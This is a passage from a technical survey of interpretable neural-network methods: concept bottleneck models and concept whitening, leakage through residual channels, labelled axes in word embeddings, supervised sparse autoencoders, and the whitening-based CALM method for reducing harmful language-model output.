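For one X-ray, the model predicts n = 1 and s = 2.5, which gives 1.8 and rounds to grade 2. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is an image artefact and sets s to 0. Without retraining, the model now gives 0.8, which rounds to grade 1.

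This kind of correction is called an intervention. It changes a number inside the model and doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the knee itself. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a "swelling" concept could improve a prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as the two usually occur together.

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded values. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error in predicted knee severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, since its predictor had been trained on true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, because its neurons did not follow their labels closely enough for the predictor to work properly with true values. Corrections also worked less well with a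 linear predictor than with a small three-layer network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

The knee task suits this method unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade. The corrected values therefore provide much of the information needed to predict the grade.

The bird results depend on how Koh and colleagues cleaned the noisy attribute labels. They gave every bird the majority label for its species, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The cleaned attributes therefore nearly identify the species. Zabounidis and colleagues trained bottleneck models on both versions of the labels. With cleaned labels, accuracy was 75%, and it rose to 99% when the model received the true attributes. With the original labels, accuracy was 47%, and it fell to 37% when the model received the recorded attributes.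 The encoder's predictions were evidently more useful than the labels it had learned from, perhaps because they averaged out some of the annotators' noise.

For birds, it is also not obvious what number to insert when correcting a concept, because the sequential and joint predictors take raw scores that can have any value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Feeding the predictor probabilities instead made corrections more effective but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

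### Predicting intentions with concept whitening

In a concept whitening layer, the radiologist's correction would change one axis out of several hundred, and later layers could still use evidence of the spur in the other axes. The named axes may therefore explain only part of the answer. A bottleneck model computes its whole answer from named numbers, although those numbers may also carry information that their names don't cover.

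*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) used concept whitening to predict what people intended to do. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want. The data were 75 recordings of people searching a damaged building in the game Minecraft for 34 injured victims. A simple program mapped what each player could have seen, and a network used this map to predict which room or victim the player would go to next.

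Nobody had recorded the players' intentions, so the researchers had to estimate them. They used a path-planning program to generate examples of the actions that lead to each goal, and trained another network to infer the likely goal from an action. They then trained the main network to predict these inferred goals and where players went next. In the main network, a concept whitening layer replaced batch normalization at the narrowest point.

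The ten concepts were three things that could be in view (a door, an ordinary victim or a critical victim), four stretches of mission time, and three levels of information players had received about the game. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted destinations.

| Concepts | Trained from scratch | Started from an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No concept whitening | 73.0% | – |
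| View only (3) | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and time (7) | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| All (10) | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Oguntola and colleagues conclude that interpretability can improve accuracy if the concepts are well chosen. But the size of the effect is hard to explain. Going from three concepts to ten doubled accuracy in their study, even though the concepts affect only the rotation. Chen and colleagues found that going from three to nine changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Oguntola and colleagues' test set had only 15 recordings, and they report no variation between training runs, so some of the differences may reflect unstable training.

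The explanations have the weakness described above, because Oguntola and colleagues treat a concept's activation as its importance for a prediction. A decision tree could tell from these activations, with 93% accuracy, whether the network had predicted a door, an ordinary victim or a critical victim. The activations therefore vary with the predictions, but the network may have based its predictions on the free axes. In the proposed use, an assistant would notice that a player is about to pass a door, see that "doesn't know what the beep means" is active, and explain the signal. This would help only if the player was really passing the door for that reason.

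### Incomplete lists and the residual channel

A bottleneck model needs a list of concepts sufficient for the whole task. In the CIFAR-100 test by Zabounidis and colleagues, the bottleneck model reached 11% accuracy. The concepts were 20 broad categories with five classes in each, so even perfect concept predictions would allow only 20% accuracy.

The usual remedy is a residual channel, a set of unlabelled numbers r(x) that the predictor receives along with the concepts:

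ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)).

On CIFAR-100 this increased accuracy to 60%. The free axes of a concept whitening layer play the same role.

The drawback is that the residual may duplicate the concepts. Suppose the knee model has a residual r that also responds to apparent spurs, and computes

ŷ = 0.3 + 0.5n + 0.1s + 0.3r.

With n = 1 and s = r = 2.5, the answer is 1.8, as before. Setting s to 0 now reduces it only to 1.55, which still rounds to grade 2. The spur still affects the answer even though the radiologist has corrected the spur concept. Koh and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested penalizing the residual for using existing concepts.

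*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Oguntola's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, uses whitening instead. It joins the concept and residual outputs into one vector and whitens it with IterNorm. It omits the learned rotation because the concept loss has already assigned a concept to each labelled coordinate, and ZCA whitening keeps the coordinates close to where they were. Training therefore needs no separate rotation steps.

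Zabounidis and colleagues then compared whitening with two penalties. One of them, the decorrelation penalty, sums the squared covariances between concepts and residual numbers, so unlike whitening it allows the concepts to correlate with one another. As printed, the formula skips the diagonal of the matrix of these covariances, so it would not penalize correlation between concept 1 and residual number 1, and so on. Skipping the diagonal makes sense for a single set of variables but not for two sets, so this may be a notation error.

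The other penalty targets mutual information. A helper network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

E[log q(r | c)] over real pairs − E[log q(r | c)] over shuffled pairs.

If the concepts reveal nothing about the residual, real and shuffled pairs look equally likely and the penalty is zero. In every model with a residual, the predictor learned from true concepts and the task loss could not alter the concept outputs. This kept leakage within the concepts from confounding the comparison.

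Besides the random-concept test described earlier, the researchers ran two others. One supplied the true concepts, which should improve the answers. The other replaced the residual with one from another picture, which should do little harm if the concept list is complete, as it nearly is for the cleaned bird labels and the knee data.

| Method | Birds, true concepts | Birds, random residual | CIFAR-100, true concepts | CIFAR-100, random residual | Knees, true concepts | Knees, random residual |
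|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 99% | – | 20% | – | 96% | – |
| Residual, no separation | 93% | 4% | 72% | 2% | 78% | 46% |
| Decorrelation penalty | 94% | 16% | 73% | 2% | 82% | 57% |
| Whitening | 96% | 22% | 68% | 2% | 90% | 56% |
| Minimizing mutual information | 96% | 44% | 83% | 11% | 94% | 66% |

Whitening helped on the knee data, where supplying every true concept raised accuracy from 71% to 90%, compared with 72% to 78% with no separation. On CIFAR-100, whitening did slightly worse than no separation. The bird results show that correcting concepts isn't a sufficient test by itself. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty both reached 96% with true concepts, but the whitened model fell to 22% with a random residual, so it still depended heavily on the residual, which it should hardly have needed.

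Incomplete whitening may be part of the reason. With 20 concepts and 64 residual numbers, the two Newton steps that Zabounidis and colleagues suggest would bring the variance along a typical direction to only about 0.06, whereas full whitening would bring it to 1. A direction with twice the typical variance would still have almost twice the typical variance afterwards, so many of the original correlations would remain.

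The researchers also tested which measure of dependence, mutual information or linear correlation, better predicts how well corrections work. Among CIFAR-100 models with eight residual numbers, estimated mutual information accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy with true concepts, and linear correlation for 13%. The pattern was less consistent on the bird data, where linear correlation accounted for 70% and mutual information for 8% among models with four residual numbers.

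Separation can also reduce accuracy if the concepts are poor. With the original noisy bird labels, the models without the mutual-information penalty reached 76% or 77% accuracy and lost at most four points when given random concepts, so they had mostly learned to ignore the concepts. The penalty made the model rely on the unreliable labels, which reduced its accuracy to 73%, and to 54% when it was given random concepts.

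### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling the concepts in every training picture by hand is expensive, so researchers have used vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. One of them, CLIP, converts a picture and a phrase such as "black wings" into two vectors, and the cosine similarity between them can be used as a concept score. Other systems output only whether the concept is present.

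In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026, first released in 2025), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tested whether these labels produce good concepts. To make the comparison fair, they gave every method the list of concepts that human annotators had used.

The machine labels varied greatly in quality. On the bird photographs, Grounding DINO, a text-guided object detector, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, meaning that 97% of the attributes it reported were present and it found 90% of those present. On CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces, the best system had a precision of only 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, 0.32, with a recall of 0.30. Debole and colleagues suspect that the shapes look too different from the pictures these systems learned from.

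The researchers then trained bottleneck models with each kind of label. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object, classify a celebrity as male or female from 39 other attributes, and identify a bird's species. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is the best.

| Source of labels | Shapes, answer F1 | Shapes, concept score | Faces, answer F1 | Faces, concept score | Birds, answer F1 | Birds, concept score |
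|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The concept score is the average AUC over all concepts. An ordinary AUC of 0.31 would mean that a model tends to score pictures without a concept higher than pictures with it, which is odd for scores designed to detect the concepts. These values are therefore safer for comparing models than for judging any one model.

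The CLIP-based model almost matched the human-labelled one on shapes and birds and beat it on faces, although its concepts were much worse in all three cases. A list of detected concepts, such as a necktie and short hair, would therefore be a poor explanation of the model's answers, however often they were right.

Leakage explains some of this. One measure of leakage compares how well the answer can be inferred from the predicted concepts and from the true ones, with 0 the best score and 1 the worst. The CLIP-based model scored 0.64 on shapes and 0.53 on faces. It scored only 0.01 on birds, but the cleaned bird attributes nearly determine the species, so the predicted concepts can add little information about the answer. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model that answers poorly will automatically get a low leakage score.

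The original versions of these systems used far more concepts, up to ten thousand phrases written by a language model. Restricting the systems to the human list reduced their accuracy on birds. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information through whether or not the concepts are correct. A test by Mahinpei and colleagues supports this view, since accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of random concepts to a hundred.

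### Forty descriptors for a molecule

For molecules, a program can produce the concept labels exactly. *GlassMol* starts with 200 chemical properties that the software RDKit calculates from a molecule's structure. GPT-4 then selects 40 that seem relevant to the task, such as predicting liver damage. An encoder learns to predict the 40 values, and a linear layer combines them into an answer. The encoder and linear layer are trained jointly, with λ = 1.

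The evaluation covered 13 data sets, each split so that the test molecules had core structures absent from the training data. With a chemical language model as the encoder, adding the bottleneck improved the AUC on all 13 and raised the average from 0.732 to 0.789. With a graph neural network, it raised the AUC on nine, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on three. The largest drop was on hERG, a test for a heart-related side effect, where the AUC fell from 0.790 to 0.695. The individual results for the graph network average 0.759 without the bottleneck and 0.770 with it. The averages printed in the paper are slightly higher, but the gain is the same to within rounding.

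These results show that a bottleneck can be competitive, but they lack an important comparison with a linear model that uses the exact property values. RDKit can calculate all 40 properties for a new molecule, so such a model would not need the encoder. If GlassMol were no more accurate than this model, its encoder would be unnecessary. Any extra accuracy would have to come from information in its predicted properties that the true values do not contain. Such leakage is a real possibility because training is joint and the predicted values can vary freely.

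The explanations are exact in the sense that each property contributes its predicted value times its coefficient, and these contributions plus a constant add up to the score before it is converted to a probability. But a contribution also depends on where zero falls on the property's scale. If the model used molecular weight in daltons, even an ordinary drug would get a large contribution from it. Centring each property at its average would make the contribution more useful, because it would then measure how far this molecule's molecular weight shifts the prediction compared with a typical molecule's.

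### Language models with a concept layer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built concept layers into language models that classify or generate text. Their classifiers were competitive with ordinary models and sometimes better. In the text generators, individual neurons detect named concepts, and a user can change those neurons' activations to steer the output or make the model unlearn an unwanted concept. Generating text is harder for a bottleneck than grading knee X-rays, because no short list of concepts determines the next word.

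Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with a much longer list of concepts. The model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It splits its internal representation into about 33,000 known, labeled concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts without labels, and a residual. The concepts affect the score of each possible next token through a linear layer, so the score is a sum of separate contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

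Steerling-8B had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two older models that needed more computing power to train. On held-out text, the concepts contributed more than 84% of the token scores and the residual contributed the rest. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the percentage alone that the model depends little on the residual, because it tests what the model can do without it.

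However, the 84% combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts people had named. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some discovered concepts have clear meanings, including British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. Others could duplicate known concepts, as a residual can. Suppressing a known concept might then have little effect. Researchers could check this by randomizing the known concepts and leaving the discovered ones in place.

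The known concepts detect their subjects in text with an AUC of 96.2%. With so many concepts, most are probably rare, so even this AUC would allow many false alarms.

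## Word embeddings and sparse features with labelled dimensions

Four years before concept whitening, language researchers were using rotations to give the coordinates of word embeddings a meaning. Word embeddings are tables that assign each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from large collections of text by adjusting them until their inner products predict which words occur near one another. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "truck" and "bike", therefore get similar vectors.

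Rotating all the word vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the training objective has the same value whichever set of axes is used. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) examined the GloVe coordinates on which "mathematics" has its most extreme values. On one of them, the other words with extreme values included "robes", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

### Rotating sentiment onto one axis

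Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, used word lists to choose a better rotation. Their method, Densifier, starts from a lexicon that labels some words +1 and others −1, for example as positive or negative in sentiment. Let e_v and e_w be the vectors of two labelled words and q the axis for sentiment. Densifier looks for the q that minimizes

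(1 − α) Σ_same |qᵀ(e_v − e_w)| − α Σ_different |qᵀ(e_v − e_w)|,

where one sum runs over pairs of words with the same label, the other over pairs with different labels, and α sets their relative weight. The result should place "peace" close to "like" on the sentiment axis and far from "war". Densifier can fit separate axes for sentiment, concreteness and word frequency at the same time, as parts of one orthogonal matrix Q. This assumes that the three properties are uncorrelated, which Rothe and his co-authors acknowledge may not hold for other properties.

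After each gradient step, Q is no longer orthogonal. Densifier therefore computes the singular value decomposition USVᵀ of the updated matrix and replaces the matrix with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal one. (The exact solution for concept whitening with fixed features uses the same formula.) This replacement makes training sensitive to the step size, because after a large step the nearest orthogonal matrix is practically a random new rotation. Rothe and colleagues start with a large step size and reduce it by 1% each time. The loss typically stays flat at first and then falls steeply within about 50 steps.

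They tested the sentiment and concreteness axes by ranking words, mostly ones held out of training, and comparing the rankings with labels in existing lexicons. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Sentiment scored between 0.54 and 0.66 across five languages, and concreteness scored 0.62 in English, which means about 81% of pairs were in the right order. For frequency, they compared the ranking with word2vec's own frequency order. Even though the training and test words overlapped, the score in English was only 0.36, probably because rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones. The ten Twitter words ranked most positive included "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training lexicon contained no hashtags.

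About 300 labelled words were enough for good results. A single coordinate ranked words by sentiment about as well as larger subspaces did, whereas accuracy with the directions of greatest variance began to fall below about 100 dimensions. In a tweet classification test, cutting the vectors from 400 coordinates to four lowered accuracy only from 66.6% to 64.6%. But the classifier also received scores from sentiment lexicons, which may have made up for some of the lost information.

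Rothe and colleagues say the new coordinates concentrate all the information relevant to the task. Their results show that one coordinate is enough to rank words by sentiment, but not that the remaining coordinates contain no information about sentiment.

### The closed-form version

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found that squaring the distances makes the problem solvable without gradient steps. Write d for the difference e_v − e_w. Their method, DensRay, maximizes qᵀAq over unit vectors q, where

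A = α₁ Σ_different ddᵀ − α₂ Σ_same ddᵀ.

The solution is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, so there is no step size to choose.

The solution is even simpler when there are equally many positive and negative words. Let S₊ and S₋ be the covariance matrices of the two groups, and δ the mean of the positive words minus the mean of the negative ones. The average of ddᵀ is S₊ + S₋ + δδᵀ over pairs with different labels and S₊ + S₋ over pairs with the same label. If both averages have equal weight, the covariances cancel and A = δδᵀ. The best axis then points along δ, from the average negative word to the average positive one. All the other eigenvalues of A are zero, so DensRay doesn't determine a second axis.

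The concept whitening objective uses no negative pairs. Centring the data partly compensates for this, and fully compensates if the data consist only of the positive and negative words. In that case the positive mean points along δ, so an axis fitted to the positive examples alone is the same as DensRay's. Negative examples still help in cases like the cropped photographs, because δ leaves out whatever all the crops share.

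Whitening changes the direction too. In the original coordinates, concept whitening's axis for a single concept would point along Σ⁻¹δ, which takes the correlations between coordinates into account. This could explain a result that surprised Dufter and Schütze. Averaged over eight ranking tests, DensRay scored 0.581 and Densifier 0.580, but a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary gives the axis, scored 0.618. Like whitening, a trained classifier can allow for correlations, which a difference of means ignores.

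DensRay was more stable than Densifier. When the researchers trained both on 40 random subsets of a concreteness lexicon, Densifier occasionally did much worse at two of the subset sizes, and removing the orthogonality repair prevented these failures. However, DensRay can only fit multiple concepts one at a time. If two concepts overlap, the first is assigned the direction that fits it best, and the second is limited to the remaining directions.

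Dufter and Schütze also found a gender axis, a single coordinate, and deleted it. Before that, "actress" had a cosine of 0.46 with "woman" and 0.23 with "man", the largest gap towards "woman" of any occupation on their list. Afterwards the largest such gap was about half that size, at 0.11 for "lawyer". The other 299 coordinates still distinguish the sexes to some extent, although some occupations' gaps may also have causes unrelated to gender.

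### Scales between opposites

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gave up perpendicular axes in order to use many more named ones. It took 1,468 pairs of antonyms, such as hot and cold, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's to get a direction for each pair. POLAR then describes every word as a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights are the word's new coordinates.

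For example, suppose the embedding has two coordinates, the direction from cold to hot is (2, 0), and the direction from soft to hard is (1, 1). If a word's vector is (−1, 0.5), it equals −0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1), so POLAR places the word towards "cold" and "hard". Without the soft–hard scale, the best weight on the temperature scale would be −0.5. A word's temperature score therefore depends on which other scales are on the list.

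With 1,468 scales and 300 original coordinates, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce each word's vector. POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the list contained the same scale twice, each copy would get half the weight, so a word may score low on a scale only because similar scales share the weight. When the number of scales is close to 300, the weights are almost or fully determined, and nearly parallel scales can require very large weights of opposite sign. Mathew and colleagues found the results near 300 scales unreliable and left those results out of their graphs.

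POLAR turns out to have something in common with whitening. Put the antonym directions into the rows of a matrix D. When there are more scales than coordinates, the scores for a word with vector e are D(DᵀD)⁻¹e, and the inner product of two words' scores is

e_vᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹e_w.

Whitening produces the same expression with the covariance matrix Σ in place of DᵀD. POLAR therefore shrinks the directions in which antonyms differ most and stretches the others. This may be why GloVe vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better after the change on seven of nine data sets, though word2vec vectors did worse on eight. Performance on other tasks, such as sorting news articles and completing analogies, rose or fell by less than 5%.

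To test POLAR's scales with people, the researchers showed three annotators ten scales for each of 100 words. Five were the scales on which the word scored highest in absolute value, and the other five were random picks from the lower half. The annotators chose the five that best described the word. Their most popular choice was one of POLAR's top five for 87.6% of words, compared with 50% by chance. All five of their choices matched POLAR's top five for 8.6% of words, compared with about 0.5% by chance. The annotators agreed with each other on only 2.4 scales per word on average.

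This is good evidence that the top one or two scales are relevant. But the annotators did not judge whether the word was at the correct end of a scale, and the alternatives were easy to reject because they came from the lower half. Some scales are also poorly named. The top scales for "apple" include apple–orange and company–loneliness, and those for "phone" include fix–science.

### Sparse coordinates without labels

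SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, turns each 300-number vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them close to zero, without using word lists. The motivation comes from studies in which people listed the properties of things. People describe Pittsburgh by its bridges and erratic weather, and don't mention that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

A small network is trained to compute the 1,000 numbers and rebuild the original vector from them. Its training loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first applies when a coordinate's average over all words exceeds a target of 0.15. This penalty alone would allow a coordinate to be 0.15 for every word, which is not sparse, so the second pushes each activation z towards 0 or 1. It equals z(1 − z), which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5.

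Sparsity favours some axes over others, whereas inner products do not, because they stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. For example, the code (1, 0) has one active coordinate, but rotating it by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two. A preference for sparse codes can therefore pick out axes without labels, provided that the data consist of only a few active parts at a time.

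Subramanian and colleagues tested the coordinates with a word intrusion task. Online workers saw the four words with the highest values on a coordinate, mixed with a fifth word that had a low value on it, and tried to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| Starting vectors | Original coordinates | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
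|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The original coordinates were barely better than chance. SPINE's coordinates often separated different senses of a word. For "remote", one coordinate had "villages" and "huts" among its top words, and another had "button" and "click".

Word intrusion tests whether the words that score highest on a coordinate share a theme, while the POLAR test checks whether names chosen beforehand suit a word. A coordinate can pass the intrusion test even if no one can name its theme precisely. It is also hard to tell from four words what a mid-range value means, or whether other coordinates contain the same theme.

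Using 2,000 or more coordinates made them easier to interpret but much less useful for other tasks, while using 500 made them harder to interpret. If each word had its own coordinate, every coordinate would have a clear meaning, but the code would no longer show that "truck" resembles "bike".

### More concepts than axes

A layer with d coordinates has at most d perpendicular axes, so 660 concepts could not each have their own axis in ResNet18's 512 channels. Concept whitening has the same limit, and assigning a concept to every axis would leave none for anything else. A language model with a few thousand coordinates per layer presumably distinguishes far more concepts than it has coordinates in a layer.

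Directions that are not perpendicular can represent more concepts than perpendicular ones, as long as few of the concepts are present at once. For example, three unit vectors 120° apart in a plane can represent three concepts. If only the first concept is present, the inner products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the concept. If two are present, the outputs after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify both concepts but understate their strength. If all three are present, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Interpretability researchers use the term superposition for storing more concepts than there are dimensions.

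A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It has the same basic form as SPINE, and *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) groups SPINE with the later autoencoders for language models under the heading of sparse dictionary learning. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of features,

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),

and its decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. A typical training loss is

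‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where the second term penalizes active features. The network under study stays unchanged.

The penalty also pushes activations below the features' true strength. If one feature with a unit-length direction has a true strength of 1, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this. One keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on their size. The other uses separate calculations to decide whether a feature is present and how strong it is.

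Wider autoencoders tend to separate concepts better. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), autoencoders with about 65,000 features had less overlap between the activations for different concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that greater width and sparsity made features more monosemantic, or more specific to a single concept. It also checked its measure of monosemanticity in a large study with people. But training doesn't guarantee a feature for any particular concept, and two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

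### Assigning features to labelled concepts

Supervised sparse autoencoders reserve some features for concepts chosen beforehand and leave the rest free, much as concept whitening divides its axes. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this with a Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE), which they trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. The G-SAE had 24,576 features, of which at most 2,048 could be active at a time. An added loss trains each reserved feature to be 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers.

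Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) multiplies a capacity by the average of a local score and a global score. The capacity is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept, on a balanced test where guessing gives 0.5. The local score is twice the drop in that accuracy after removing the best feature and using the next best. The global score is high if adding more features barely improves accuracy. The average FMS was 0.27 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.52 for the guided one.

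For each of the 26 concepts, the assigned feature was the most informative. An ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features on average to match the assigned feature's accuracy. The local scores also show how much information about the concept the other features still contain. The last column of this table is calculated from these scores.

| Concept | Best feature, ordinary | Assigned feature, guided | Best other feature, guided |
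|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Private information (average) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Even without the assigned feature, the guided autoencoder has another feature that detects the concept as well as the best one in an ordinary autoencoder. The labels produced a better detector but did not remove the concept from the other features. This is expected because the added loss trains only the reserved features and doesn't penalize duplicates elsewhere. Duplicates don't change the global score either, since a copy adds no accuracy. Härle and colleagues also saw some activation in the features for related concepts, and suggest penalizing correlation or mutual information between features.

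The guided features helped steer the model's output. The researchers added a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and scored the resulting text for both the intended change and text quality. For removing private information, the score was 0.41 without steering, 0.47 with an ordinary autoencoder and 0.53 with the guided one. For reducing toxicity, the guided autoencoder scored 0.98, barely above the 0.97 of two simpler methods that use no autoencoder.

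### Keeping concepts out of the free features

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on correlation between the reserved and free features. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies of 1,000 people, then trained an autoencoder on one of its layers. The autoencoder had 10,000 free features and six reserved ones, called slots, one for each kind of question a user could ask: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

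Training began with reconstruction alone, and a later stage added three losses. A label loss trained the correct slot to be the most active, the correlation penalty separated slots from free features, and a value loss trained the correct slot's activation to predict the first token of the answer. In layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for 91.2% of questions with unfamiliar wording.

To test whether the slots affect the model, the researchers asked one question and added the decoder direction of another slot. If someone asks for a person's birth date and the "university" direction is added, the model should name that person's university. This worked in 84.7% of cases according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8%. Leaving out one loss at a time showed what each contributes:

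| Training | Correct slot most active, unfamiliar wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No label loss | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No correlation penalty | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No value loss | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the correlation penalty, the slots still identified the type of most questions, but editing them had almost no effect on the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concept information leaking into the free features. Some leakage may remain even with the penalty, because it removes only linear dependence, and they report no direct test of how well the free features predict the question type. In the last row, the slots did no better than chance, which is puzzling because the label loss was still training the model to activate the correct slot.

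The value loss is designed to put extra information into the slots. A "university" slot that also encodes which university it is contains more than its label describes, which counts as leakage under the definition used for other concept models. In practice, the slots seem to have encoded little of this information. The reported value loss of about 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 3% for the right first token, so the claim that the slots guarantee enough information to predict the answer is too strong. The swaps are further evidence, because the added direction is the same for every person, yet the model usually names the right person's university. The slot therefore selects the type of answer, and the specific university must come from elsewhere in the network.

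A single slot's activation is also hard to interpret without the others. The label loss applies a softmax, which depends only on the differences between slots. Activations of 5 on the correct slot and 1 on the rest give the same loss as 9 on the correct slot and 5 on the rest, so a value of 5 can mean either "yes" or "no". This may help explain AlignSAE's low score of 0.173 on the mutual information gap, which measures how much more the best slot reveals about a concept than the second-best slot does. Perfect slots would score about 0.93 if the six question types are equally common and each concept is a yes-or-no variable. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.000, so the paper describes the improvement as "infinite". G-SAE avoids the ambiguity by training each reserved feature towards its own yes-or-no label.

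The gap between detection and control was larger on harder tests. For questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 possible relations, the correct slot was the most active every time, but swaps succeeded in only 7.86% of cases. Swaps with an ordinary autoencoder succeeded in at most 2.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model spreads this computation over many positions in the text, so changing one activation can't redirect it. With 91 relations from a real knowledge base, the correct slot was the most active for 98.7% of training questions but only 75.7% of new ones.

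*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) extends the covariance penalty to every pair of features, without labels. Its autoencoder has only 256 features for a layer of 1,024 coordinates, so it gives up the usual reason for a sparse code, which is to have more features than coordinates. Larger codes are harder to decorrelate. If features were a linear function of the layer, at most 1,024 of them could be uncorrelated and have unit variance. Setting most activations to zero makes the function nonlinear and removes this strict limit.

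### Attaching labels after training

Labels can also help people choose among the features of an ordinary autoencoder. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in language models, and simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that part of the problem was how researchers had named the features. Choosing features with labelled data sets, instead of descriptions written by a language model, made steering substantially more effective, though still not quite as effective as instructing the model to include the concept in its answers.

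*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to compare the inputs. Such a score could cover all the free features, whereas FMS needs a labelled data set for each concept. Like the word intrusion test, though, it can only indicate that a feature has a consistent meaning. Checking whether "toxicity" is the right name for that feature still requires labelled examples.

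## Whitening and concept directions in language models

Researchers can also whiten and rotate the activations of a language model that has finished training. They compute the whitening and rotation matrices once, from stored activations, and do not change the model's weights. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, used this approach to make answers to harmful requests less harmful.

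### Removing axes as the model answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. Its last layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B), which determines the probability of every possible next token. A method called CALM changes this vector.

To prepare the matrices, Belo and colleagues took about 4,000 harmful requests, each with one answer that complied and one that declined, and added answers to everyday requests. They averaged the token vectors of each answer and computed a whitening matrix from all the averages. In the whitened space, they removed the direction of the average everyday answer so that general features of style would not dominate. They then used singular value decomposition to find the K directions along which the harmful answers extend furthest, and did the same for the harmless answers. After whitening, all the answers taken together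 vary equally in every direction, which makes the directions found for each group more specific to that group.

An orthogonal matrix Q then places the 2K directions on the first 2K axes. It maximizes the same kind of objective as Chen and colleagues used, with the directions in place of example pictures. At every token, CALM computes

x̃ = μ + W⁻¹QPQᵀW(x − μ),

where P is a diagonal matrix with 0 for the K harmful axes and 1 for all the others. It thus whitens and rotates the vector, sets the harmful coordinates to zero and maps the result back.

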